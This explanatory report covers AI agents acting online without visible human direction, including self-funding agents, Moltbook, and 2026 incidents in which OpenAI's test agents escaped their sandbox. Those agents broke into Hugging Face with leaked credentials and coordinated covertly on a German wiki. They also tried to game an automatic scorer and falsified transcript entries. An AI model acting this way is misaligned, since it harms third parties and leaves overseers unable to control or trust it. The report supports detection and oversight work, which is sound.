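# AI agents acting online and in markets without visible human direction: detection and regulatory preparedness

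## What is an AI agent without visible human direction?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, code, online accounts or payment methods. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent asked to sell a used bicycle may write the advertisement, open an account on a marketplace, haggle with buyers and collect the money without needing anyone to approve each step.

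The developer is the company or group that built the underlying AI model. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and could stop it. The persons affected include the buyer of the bicycle, the owner of the marketplace and the other party to a trade. They usually deal only with the agent and see neither the developer nor the operator. The developer may also see little, because many operators reach a model through an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own computers and sells access to them. Others use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge.

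An AI agent acts "without visible human direction" when outsiders see no sign that a person is directing it, whether or not someone is. A request sent to a website or an order sent to an exchange may not show whether a person decided on it a second ago, gave the agent a general instruction last month, or died last year and left the agent running.

### Four cases that look alike

When an agent has a hidden operator, a person is in charge but stays out of view, either on purpose or because nobody asked for a name. As with other anonymous wrongdoing, the remedy is to find that person. This requires attribution, which means linking the agent's acts to a particular developer or operator. Investigators can then use the law that applies to anyone else.

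An escaped agent acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, without their intending it. Someone can stop the agent and would normally want to, but may not know that anything is wrong, so warning them quickly does more good than looking for a culprit. In a server log, an escaped agent can look just like one with a hidden operator. Investigators who confuse the two may search for a culprit who does not exist while the developer goes unwarned, or they may believe a person who directed the agent but claims it acted by itself.

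An orphaned agent keeps running after its operator has died, lost interest or lost access. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers such agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together and no single party controls. The paper is design fiction built around a mock technical standard dated 2035, so it explores what could happen and does not record real cases. A blockchain's rules do not distinguish between a wallet whose owner has died and one whose owner is temporarily inactive. Identifiers, oversight duties and liability all depend on an operator who keeps watching and can be found, so when an agent is orphaned, a court has nobody to whom it can address an order. Somebody has to take over the agent, or a company that supplies it has to cut it off.

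A self-funding agent earns enough to pay for its own computing and services. An operator may still control it and collect the surplus, so self-funding does not show that an agent lacks human direction. Most agents stop when someone stops paying for them, but a self-funding agent can keep running, so authorities that want to stop it have to turn to whoever holds its funds or sells it computing.

An agent can be several of these at once. For example, an orphan with no income is a nuisance only until its prepaid credit runs out, but an orphan that also funds itself can keep running after that.

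### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-sovereign if it can keep itself running by getting and spending its own resources, without continuing human involvement. The paper describes four levels leading to self-sovereignty.

At level 1 the agent uses tools and carries out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and money. Ending the program or cancelling the passwords easily stops it. At level 2 the agent holds and spends its own funds, and its income covers its costs. It would typically keep the funds in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the secret key can control and which requires no legal identity. The agent still runs on one host, though, so closing that account stops it however much money it has. At level 3 it can rent more machines and start copies of itself, so the other copies survive if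 one is lost. At level 4 it can also revise its own methods and code as platforms change their rules, and whoever launched it no longer needs to be involved.

Level 2 has a break-even condition, E(R) ≥ C, where R is the agent's revenue over some period, E(R) is the revenue it can expect on average, and C is its operating cost over the same period. Qu and colleagues divide C into five parts. The table below lists them with invented amounts to show how they add up.

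| Weekly item (invented figures) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected revenue: 20 jobs tried at $50 each, 12% accepted | $120 |
| Running the model (inference) | $60 |
| Outside tools | $15 |
| Server and storage | $12 |
| Transaction fees | $3 |
| Failed and repeated attempts | $20 |
| Total operating cost | $110 |
| Expected surplus | $10 |

This agent meets the condition by $10. If clients accept only 10% of its work, revenue drops to $100 and the agent no longer meets it. But the condition concerns averages. With an independent 12% chance on each of 20 jobs, the agent earns nothing in about one week in thirteen and still owes $110. Without savings, it runs out of money in such a week even though it satisfies the condition. Conversely, an agent with large savings can run at a loss for years. Qu and colleagues give their agent a reserve, and the size of that reserve matters as much as the weekly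 balance for how long the agent will last.

Level 3 also requires new copies to start faster than other people take copies down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). To use invented numbers again, a family of ten copies that starts three new ones a week and loses two grows by one a week. If it starts two and loses three, it is gone in ten weeks. The inequality suits takedowns that happen one at a time. It is less informative if every copy buys its model from the same inference provider, because that provider can stop them all with a single refusal. Each new copy also adds its own costs, and copies that compete for the same jobs may push one another below break-even.

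Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that no full example exists yet. They also expect early ones to share a wallet with their makers or give them part of the surplus, because the makers will want to be paid. If that is right, most of the first self-funding agents will have an operator and a trail of payments leading to that operator.

### Does any agent pay its own way?

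Part of the caution in *Self-Sovereign Agent* comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D design and video. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5%, which is now out of date. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the human professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

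According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the 240 projects are worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $600 each. An agent paid only for accepted work could then expect to earn roughly $95 per project attempted with Fable 5, $50 with Opus 4.8 and $38 with GPT-5.5. The testers capped spending at $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. An agent that always spent up to the cap would lose money with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 and roughly break even with Opus 4.8, but one that spent well under the cap could make a profit. These estimates are rough because they assume that accepted projects carry an average price, and they leave out platform fees, the work of finding clients, and the harm to a seller's reputation when five clients in six reject the work.

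Newer models do better but are not yet dependable employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on routine tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But an agent can cover its costs without being a good employee. Qu and colleagues argue that it only needs to make a profit in one narrow trade, or some of the time.

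There is little evidence of AI agents earning enough to cover their own running costs. Qu and colleagues mention one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that, according to its maker, costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous use. Because these figures come from different systems and the income covers only one week, they don't show that an agent can support itself over time.

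The best-documented case of an agent with its own money is Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which sells computing power, launched in December 2024. Each Spore.fun agent issues a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends mostly on its popularity, and pays for its computing with the proceeds. If the token reaches a valuation of $500,000, the agent may produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If it falls short within a set time, for example 14 days, the agent deletes itself. Hu and Rong (2025) followed the agents for four months and interviewed two of the developers for *Spore in the Wild*, which reports that the self-funding and reproduction worked as designed.

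The family produced thirteen descendants over four generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still running. In the race described at level 3, takedowns and failures had outpaced replication. The surviving agent had $114,072 in its wallet, enough for about thirteen years at a dollar an hour, so at least one agent has held enough money to cover its own costs for a long time. The money came from people speculating on a token, which is more like fundraising than a wage, and the balance does not show that income will continue. Qu and colleagues write that most agents of this type have a single source of income, usually meme coins, which a policy change on one platform can end.

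### What a wallet changes

A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI agent make payments without a person approving each one, which a conventional bank's systems can also allow, but it does not make the agent autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists as a misconception the common industry claim that an agent with a wallet is autonomous because it can earn, spend and survive by itself. The paper distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. The first is the ability to act on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, which current agents have a good deal of, and the second is resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet provides neither, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch them off.

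Hu and Rong found plenty of human intervention in Spore.fun, although Phala advertises agents that evolve "without human intervention". The agents ran in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot look into or alter, and the keys to their wallets stayed inside. But the developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent. They also wrote patches to protect later generations after fast traders bought up new tokens at launch and ruined the offspring's chances. X, the social network where the agents found their buyers, could suspend their accounts at any time. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held a parent agent's token voted on the characteristics of its children.

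A stricter trial took place in 2024, when the AI company Nous Research and several collaborators put an agent called TEE_HEE on X. According to Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free*, only the sealed hardware held the account's password, so the makers could not post in the agent's name or delete its posts. They could still "pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. The agent also depended on an outside service for its language model, and the system released the passwords to the makers after seven days.

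Sealed hardware can take away a person's control over what an agent does without taking away control over whether it runs. Both examples support Allen and colleagues' objection, though it assumes that others can find the server operator and that the operator is willing to act. That assumption would be less secure for an agent spread across many hosts in several countries, each taking payment from strangers. The same survey lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. TEE_HEE, by contrast, ran on a single machine. Spore.fun's agents all rented from the network whose team had built them, so their offspring still depended on the same host.

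### Moltbook and the people behind it

The opposite mistake is to think that agents are acting independently when people are influencing what they do. Moltbook, a discussion forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents had founded a religion about crustaceans and written manifestos against humanity, and they appeared to be inventing a secret language. Commentators around the world took this as a sign that machines were acting on their own.

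The security company Wiz then found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. People could also post while posing as agents. Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Even a list of owners would not have shown who was behind a given post because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, anyone holding an agent's access token could act as that agent.

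Owning an agent is different from directing it. A person with 88 agents may leave most of them alone. On Moltbook, owners wrote the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the agents were not fully autonomous, but acknowledges that some owners probably gave them wide latitude.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much people intervened after that. The software behind most of the agents woke them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, and human prompting should make them less even. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a value of about 0.1, while intervals of 0.1, 0.2 and 11.7 hours, which have the same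 mean, give a value well above 1. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group, and the rest in between. None of six themes that had spread widely, including the religion and the manifestos, started with a clearly autonomous account.

These percentages deserve less trust than the ownership figures. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running late in its data and found 99 of them irregular, yet at least half of each account's actions came within four minutes of the previous one, which is too fast for a person to keep up. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence that a person is directing the account. The two studies differ somewhat, since Li timed only posts and *Form Without Function*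 also included comments. Li's main check on the method is also weak. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's access. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% were irregular, which Li interprets as people returning first while scheduled agents waited for their owners to reconnect them. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% over the next few days and explains this by saying that scheduled agents needed no reconnecting, which contradicts the first explanation.

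The same data suggest what may happen to orphaned agents. Of 629 accounts that looked autonomous early on, 474 (75.4%) posted nothing later, and Li suspects that many were experiments whose owners had moved on. If so, neglected agents usually stop posting. But fourteen days is a short time for judging whether an account has been abandoned, and the reset may explain some of the silence.

Four accounts on Moltbook wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in the early data, and almost all of them on a single day. Where several of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to one human controller, although their comments varied more in content than that would suggest. No person typed those comments one by one, but somebody very probably decided to have them posted. A timing test can at best show whether a machine did the posting,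 so victims of a hidden operator would need another way to find the person who set the machine to work.

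## Who noticed the agents that acted out of sight in 2026, and how late?

Visitors to Moltbook knew that the site was for agents. But in the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote to websites and broke into computers whose owners did not know an agent was there. These were escaped agents. OpenAI both developed and operated them, and had not intended them to do any of this. The detection lag is the time between an agent's first unauthorised act and the point when a given party recognises it as such, so the website owner, the developer and the public each have their own lag.

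### A forgotten German wiki

DseWiki is a little-used, 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that any visitor can edit. People had edited it about 20 times in the previous decade. Then agents edited it about 17,000 times, nearly all within a month. The researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reconstructed the episode from the wiki's public records and published their account on collusion.wiki.

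They think the agents were working on a timed research test. A typical test had five questions, many of them about official statistics. An agent had perhaps 15 minutes for the first question, then a long break, then about a minute for each of the rest. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an answer left in a public place could save the next agent a lot of time. The agents were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way around this and used the wiki as a notice board.

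Most of the dates below come from the researchers' report. The date of the moderator's first clean-up comes from Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first edit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edits, which are lists of links | 0 |
| 2 June | The wiki's moderator notices "spam" and deletes it | 9 |
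| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week | 23 |
| 21 June | First visits from OpenAI employees' internet addresses | 28 |
| 22 June | The agents stop, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July | 29 |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the edits | about 95 |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | 103 |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident | 104 |

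Some accounts start the case on 11 May, when agents tried to edit a different public wiki. Counting from then adds 13 days to every figure in the last column.

The moderator noticed the activity early but mistook it for spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one. On the busiest days the agents created about 400 pages and the moderator removed about 100. On 19 June, while the moderator was still treating the agents as spam, one of them posted a warning that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and the agents began making backup copies.

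Spam was a sensible guess, because automated programs have long filled neglected wikis with links and the agents' first posts were lists of links. But people usually just delete spam, without thinking to contact an AI company. So for almost three weeks, the only person outside OpenAI who was looking at the evidence had no reason to warn the company, which alone could stop the agents. The moderator's nine days therefore don't count as a detection lag in the sense used here. The moderator probably learned what the "spam" was only when the researchers or reporters got in touch, about three months after the first edit.

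### When did OpenAI know?

From 21 June, 13 addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI visited the wiki, browsing like people rather than programs. The researchers found 42 more addresses that behaved similarly and attribute them to OpenAI employees too. The agents had edited on 26 of the previous 30 days but stopped on 22 June. The researchers infer that OpenAI stepped in. The test could have ended by itself that day, but that would be quite a coincidence. The edits in early July, on a different topic, suggest that whatever OpenAI did had not affected every agent.

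If the employees understood what they were reading, OpenAI took 28 days to notice the activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, says the activity went undetected until late August, but that is true only of people outside the company. Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds more like August than June. Both dates may be right, because a research team can find and stop its own agents before senior officials hear of it.

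After the break-in at Hugging Face, described below, became public in July, the outside researchers searched the open web for traces of other agents and found the wiki. If the break-in had stayed secret, the wiki might still be unknown. Volunteers have since traced the same agents to other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026).

### How many edits, and whose?

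The published totals differ mainly because they count different things. On collusion.wiki, the researchers report about 17,000 edits to DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a cautious minimum consistent with the researchers' count, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* repeats that figure. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) writes of nearly 20,000 posts on the German site, which rounds up the total for all sites and attributes it to one. The true number is probably a little higher than the researchers' count, since some deleted pages cannot be recovered. These figures count edits or posts, not agents. The agents gave themselves more than 3,700 different names, an average of between four and five edits per name.

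Before OpenAI confirmed anything, the evidence linking the edits to it varied in strength. About half the usernames referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Of the edits, 98.5% came from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which OpenAI uses to train and run its models, but many other companies use Azure too. The stronger evidence was in the page requests. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June alone. This ties the activity to OpenAI's models, though a customer rather than OpenAI could have been using them.

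The researchers argue that the agents did not belong to a customer, because running so many would have cost an outsider a great deal, the test questions match no public test that they could find, and the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial models would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. These inferences are reasonable but not proof. The employees' visits are harder to explain any other way, because a company has little reason to send dozens of people to an inactive German wiki unless it suspects its own agents.

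Nearly all of this evidence already existed in June. DseWiki publishes its visitors' addresses, so a moderator who had suspected AI agents could have looked up their origin within the hour. Most websites keep such records private, so outside researchers could not have done the same there.

OpenAI first said it could not comment on findings it had not seen. It added that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. The researchers also think the two groups of agents were separate. Unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI's legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider internal inquiry; OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. On 5 September, 76 days after the first employees' visits, the company acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*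 (2026) quotes it saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks.

Official monitoring depended on the press. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) is dated 4 September, the date of the news reports. The entry's AI-written summary places the events in the spring of 2024, two years too early.

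### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models find and exploit software weaknesses, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the test environment, used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

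They entered those systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. The company therefore took about two days to detect them, the shortest known lag for any victim in these cases. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts 17,613 actions from 9 July onward by adding up the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a language model that sorts security alerts and groups related ones. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend accounted for part of the delay.

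Hugging Face recognised that AI agents were behind the break-in but not whose they were. It wrote that it did not know which model had powered them, and guessed that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none. In both cases it assumed that a hidden attacker was operating the agents, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. The agents had in fact escaped, and their developer did not yet know that they had broken in anywhere.

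To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first gave its records to commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally take days.

After the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates it to 16 July. The alarm that led OpenAI to the answer came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Agents in a separate test run were attacking those systems, and according to the report, this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

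The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they called Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents kept their files. Because each company had part of the evidence, they were able to trace the intrusion to OpenAI's agents in one conversation. By then nine days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and twelve since they had reached the open internet.

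### The warnings before July

Those twelve days understate the delay at OpenAI, because its agents had been getting out for weeks. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through an internal server meant only to supply them with software packages. At about that time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and saw an agent using an improvised message board on the server. The alarm of 19 July came 54 days after 26 May.

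Staff had other chances to act in between. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents probing the research network. Responders traced this to the ExploitGym test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the server down, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

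OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster reaction. Much like the wiki's moderator, the on-call staff saw the agents' activity but mistook it for something familiar, in their case the expected behavior of a security test. More alerts would not have helped much here, because people received the alert and misjudged it.

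OpenAI also says that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have classed the July activity as unsafe. It had left them out of the test to measure the models' full capabilities. If that is right, part of the delay in detection came from OpenAI's decision to leave the guardrails out, although OpenAI is judging its own guardrails.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited in METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during three visits to OpenAI's offices totaling six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message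 board.

About 1,200 agents had used that board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A flaw in the test had given many of them impossible tasks, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI (2026) first gave a slightly different explanation, saying on 21 July that the models had been after the test's solutions. Under either explanation, the agents had a narrow goal that an attacked company could hardly have guessed from their behaviour.

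In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found that agents had falsified some entries, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent ran. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' stated reasons for it always concerned the scorer and never the people at OpenAI. Still, a developer that relies on transcripts to catch its agents needs to check them against some other record.

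Blumenthal, relying on The New York Times, complains that OpenAI let the investigators see a single week of data. That is close to the truth. The period formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI did invite them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. It could remove non-public information from their text, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they themselves call often unreliable. They admit they worried that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

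OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training were out of scope, which is the most important limit on judging how late the agents were noticed. No outsider has published a check of what OpenAI's staff saw and when, so the dates for May, June and 19 July rest on the company's word. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for more information. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. A week later, Blumenthal asked how it had failed to notice so many posts, and when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites.

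### Bystanders

The agents also used computers and accounts belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, was running an application that anyone could reach without logging in. From 9 July, agents took control of the application's container, the closed-off space in which it ran, and worked from there. Modal says its own platform was never compromised. From 9 to 13 July, agents also kept files in someone's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI identified that account on 20 July, eleven days after its agents first used it.

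In an update of 28 July, OpenAI said its models had entered four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. This kind of intrusion is especially hard for an account holder to spot, because the agent logs in with a working password or key and looks like the real customer to the service. OpenAI's agents had already used other people's exposed keys to set up a relay on Hugging Face on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has found no link between that episode and the July attack.

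### The lags side by side

| Case | Who noticed | Sign | Time taken | Regulator first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | Moderator | Unwanted pages | 9 days, but took them for spam | No |
| DseWiki | OpenAI employees | Not public | 28 days to the first visit | No |
| DseWiki | Outside researchers | Deliberate search for escaped agents | About 95 days | No |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Security alerts sorted by a language model | About 2 days; 9 to learn whose agents they were | No; the company told law enforcement |
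| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Alarm about other agents, then matching credentials | 9 days from the break-in | No |
| OpenAI's research network | Internal team | Forbidden internet access | Almost at once, but 54 days until the alarm that led to a full response | No |
| Account at the unnamed company | OpenAI | Files the agents had left | 11 days | No |

No regulator is known to have noticed any of these agents first, which is unsurprising because the signs were in companies' private records or on a website that nobody read. Of the two victims whose own reaction is known, Hugging Face reacted much faster than the wiki. It had a security team and software to detect intruders, while the wiki had one volunteer with a few spare minutes in the evenings.

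The table includes only discovered cases, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Suppose 100 agents escape in May, and people find half of them after ten days but would need a year to find the rest. In December, the known cases would be fifty agents with an average lag of ten days, while the true average for all 100 would be more than six months. The cases above give no basis for estimating how many agents remain undiscovered.

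These cases are also unusually conspicuous. The agents wrote tens of thousands of messages in readable English, and many named their developer. An agent that posts once a day under an ordinary name would leave far less evidence. All of these agents came from one company's tests and training, which reflects where people looked and is little evidence of whose agents escape most often. Each agent also had an operator who wanted to stop it once the facts were clear. The sample contains no orphaned or self-funding agents, for which the wait could be much longer.

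OpenAI may have had other cases. Blumenthal's letter quotes an employee who told Time magazine that the break-in looked to outsiders like a big warning shot, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

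## Can a website tell an AI agent from a person?

DseWiki's moderator had thousands of unwanted pages to look at. An agent that books a flight or posts one comment leaves less obvious evidence, so the website has to judge it by the same signals it gets from any visitor. Fingerprinting means recognising software by the technical and behavioural traits it shows when it connects.

### What a website sees

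A website first receives the visitor's network address, which shows roughly where the connection comes from and whether it belongs to a home, a university or a data centre. The visitor's software then opens the encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and this list differs from program to program. The browser also sends headers, a few lines of text that include its name and version. Once the page loads, a script can read the screen size, the installed fonts, the number of processor cores and hundreds of similar traits, and can record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

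None of this shows who or what decided to click. As Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*, a website generally has no direct access to the computation behind a visit.

### Why the older checks fail

Older bots were mostly simple programs that ran in data centres and downloaded pages without using a real browser. Websites could block the data centres' IP addresses, look for suspicious names in the request headers, or set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines.

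An agent that runs as an extension in a person's own Chrome browser passes most of these checks without any disguise. It uses that person's home connection, and its headers and encryption list are the ones Chrome normally sends. CAPTCHAs had weakened before such agents were common. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) compared its human volunteers with published results for bots and found that bots could be faster and more accurate.

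For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues built nine test sites, each with a different defence or combination of defences. Two of the six agents they tried, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got through all nine with at least one of the models tested. Some of the defences came from Cloudflare, which more than a fifth of all websites use. One free Cloudflare set-up admitted simple download programs openly identified as such. Fayolle and colleagues believe it did so because the requests came from a university's IP addresses, which had a good reputation.

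### FP-Agent

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) also looked at behaviour in *FP-Agent*. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and replying in a forum. Seven agents did 1,000 trials each, divided among the tasks. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 records.

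Wang and colleagues turned each record into 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. They trained a classifier on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. They scored it by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of the classifier's labels that are right) and R is recall (the share of true cases it finds). A perfect score is 1. They also trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

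| Features | F1, familiar tasks | F1, worst unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 |

Browser features did worst because three of the agents produced the same browser fingerprint on a Mac. Behaviour separated them. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to their targets, and several agents entered text all at once, whereas people typed more slowly and less evenly.

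Behaviour alone was a much poorer guide on an unfamiliar task. Combining behavioural and browser features gave a higher score, 0.93, but this may overstate performance on other machines. Wang and colleagues found that the browser features largely reflected the machines on which they ran the agents, and they used the same machines for training and testing. Those features would be less useful to a website if one of these agents ran on a different machine. The classifier also labels every visitor as either human or one of seven agents, so it has no label for an eighth agent.

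Accuracy levelled off after about a minute when both kinds of feature were used together. With behaviour alone, it levelled off after about three minutes, by which time most of the agents had finished their task.

Wang and colleagues then switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, while Cloudflare's tool fully blocked only Manus and let the other six complete their tasks. The comparison is uneven, because FP-Agent had been trained on these same agents and the free controls mainly target crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. The test did not include Cloudflare's paid products. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so it was probably blocked because it identified itself. If so, the free tool recognised none of the agents that didn't identify themselves.

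### Faster and finer tests

Fayolle and colleagues tried to classify each visitor from a single request, without waiting to observe its behaviour. They collected 1,383 visits by agents, older automation tools and people. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed whole sessions in *Whose Agent Are You?*. They ran six agents 30 times each through seven web pages, asked 30 people to do the same, and added 90 sessions by three traditional crawlers. The table shows the share of visits that each team's classifier labelled correctly. The columns are not directly comparable because the teams used different agents and categories.

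| Signal | Fayolle and colleagues, single request | Kang and colleagues, whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | Not tested alone |
| Encrypted connection | 45% | 77% |
| Headers | Included in browser traits | 82% |
| Browser traits | 93% | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 86% |
| Behaviour | Not tested | 100% |
| All signals used | 99% | 100% |

Both studies show why a website needs several signals. Agents running on a person's own machine were hard to tell apart by connection alone. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical connections and headers but used the mouse and keyboard differently. That behaviour takes time to observe, and after three requests the combined classifier had an F1 of only a little over 0.6, which is too low to justify blocking anyone.

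These studies have limited human data. Fayolle and colleagues made the human visits themselves, on two Linux machines. Kang and colleagues' volunteers used a researcher's laptop, which protected their privacy but meant that the "human" connection data partly reflected that laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal the machine, the connection and header scores dropped somewhat, but the behaviour score stayed perfect.

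Detectors can also make errors because of the labels they have to choose from. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to classify visitors as humans or bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by a Claude agent. Three of the detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the sessions as human, while the fourth classified every session as a bot. With "agent" added as a third label, the detectors correctly identified every agent session.

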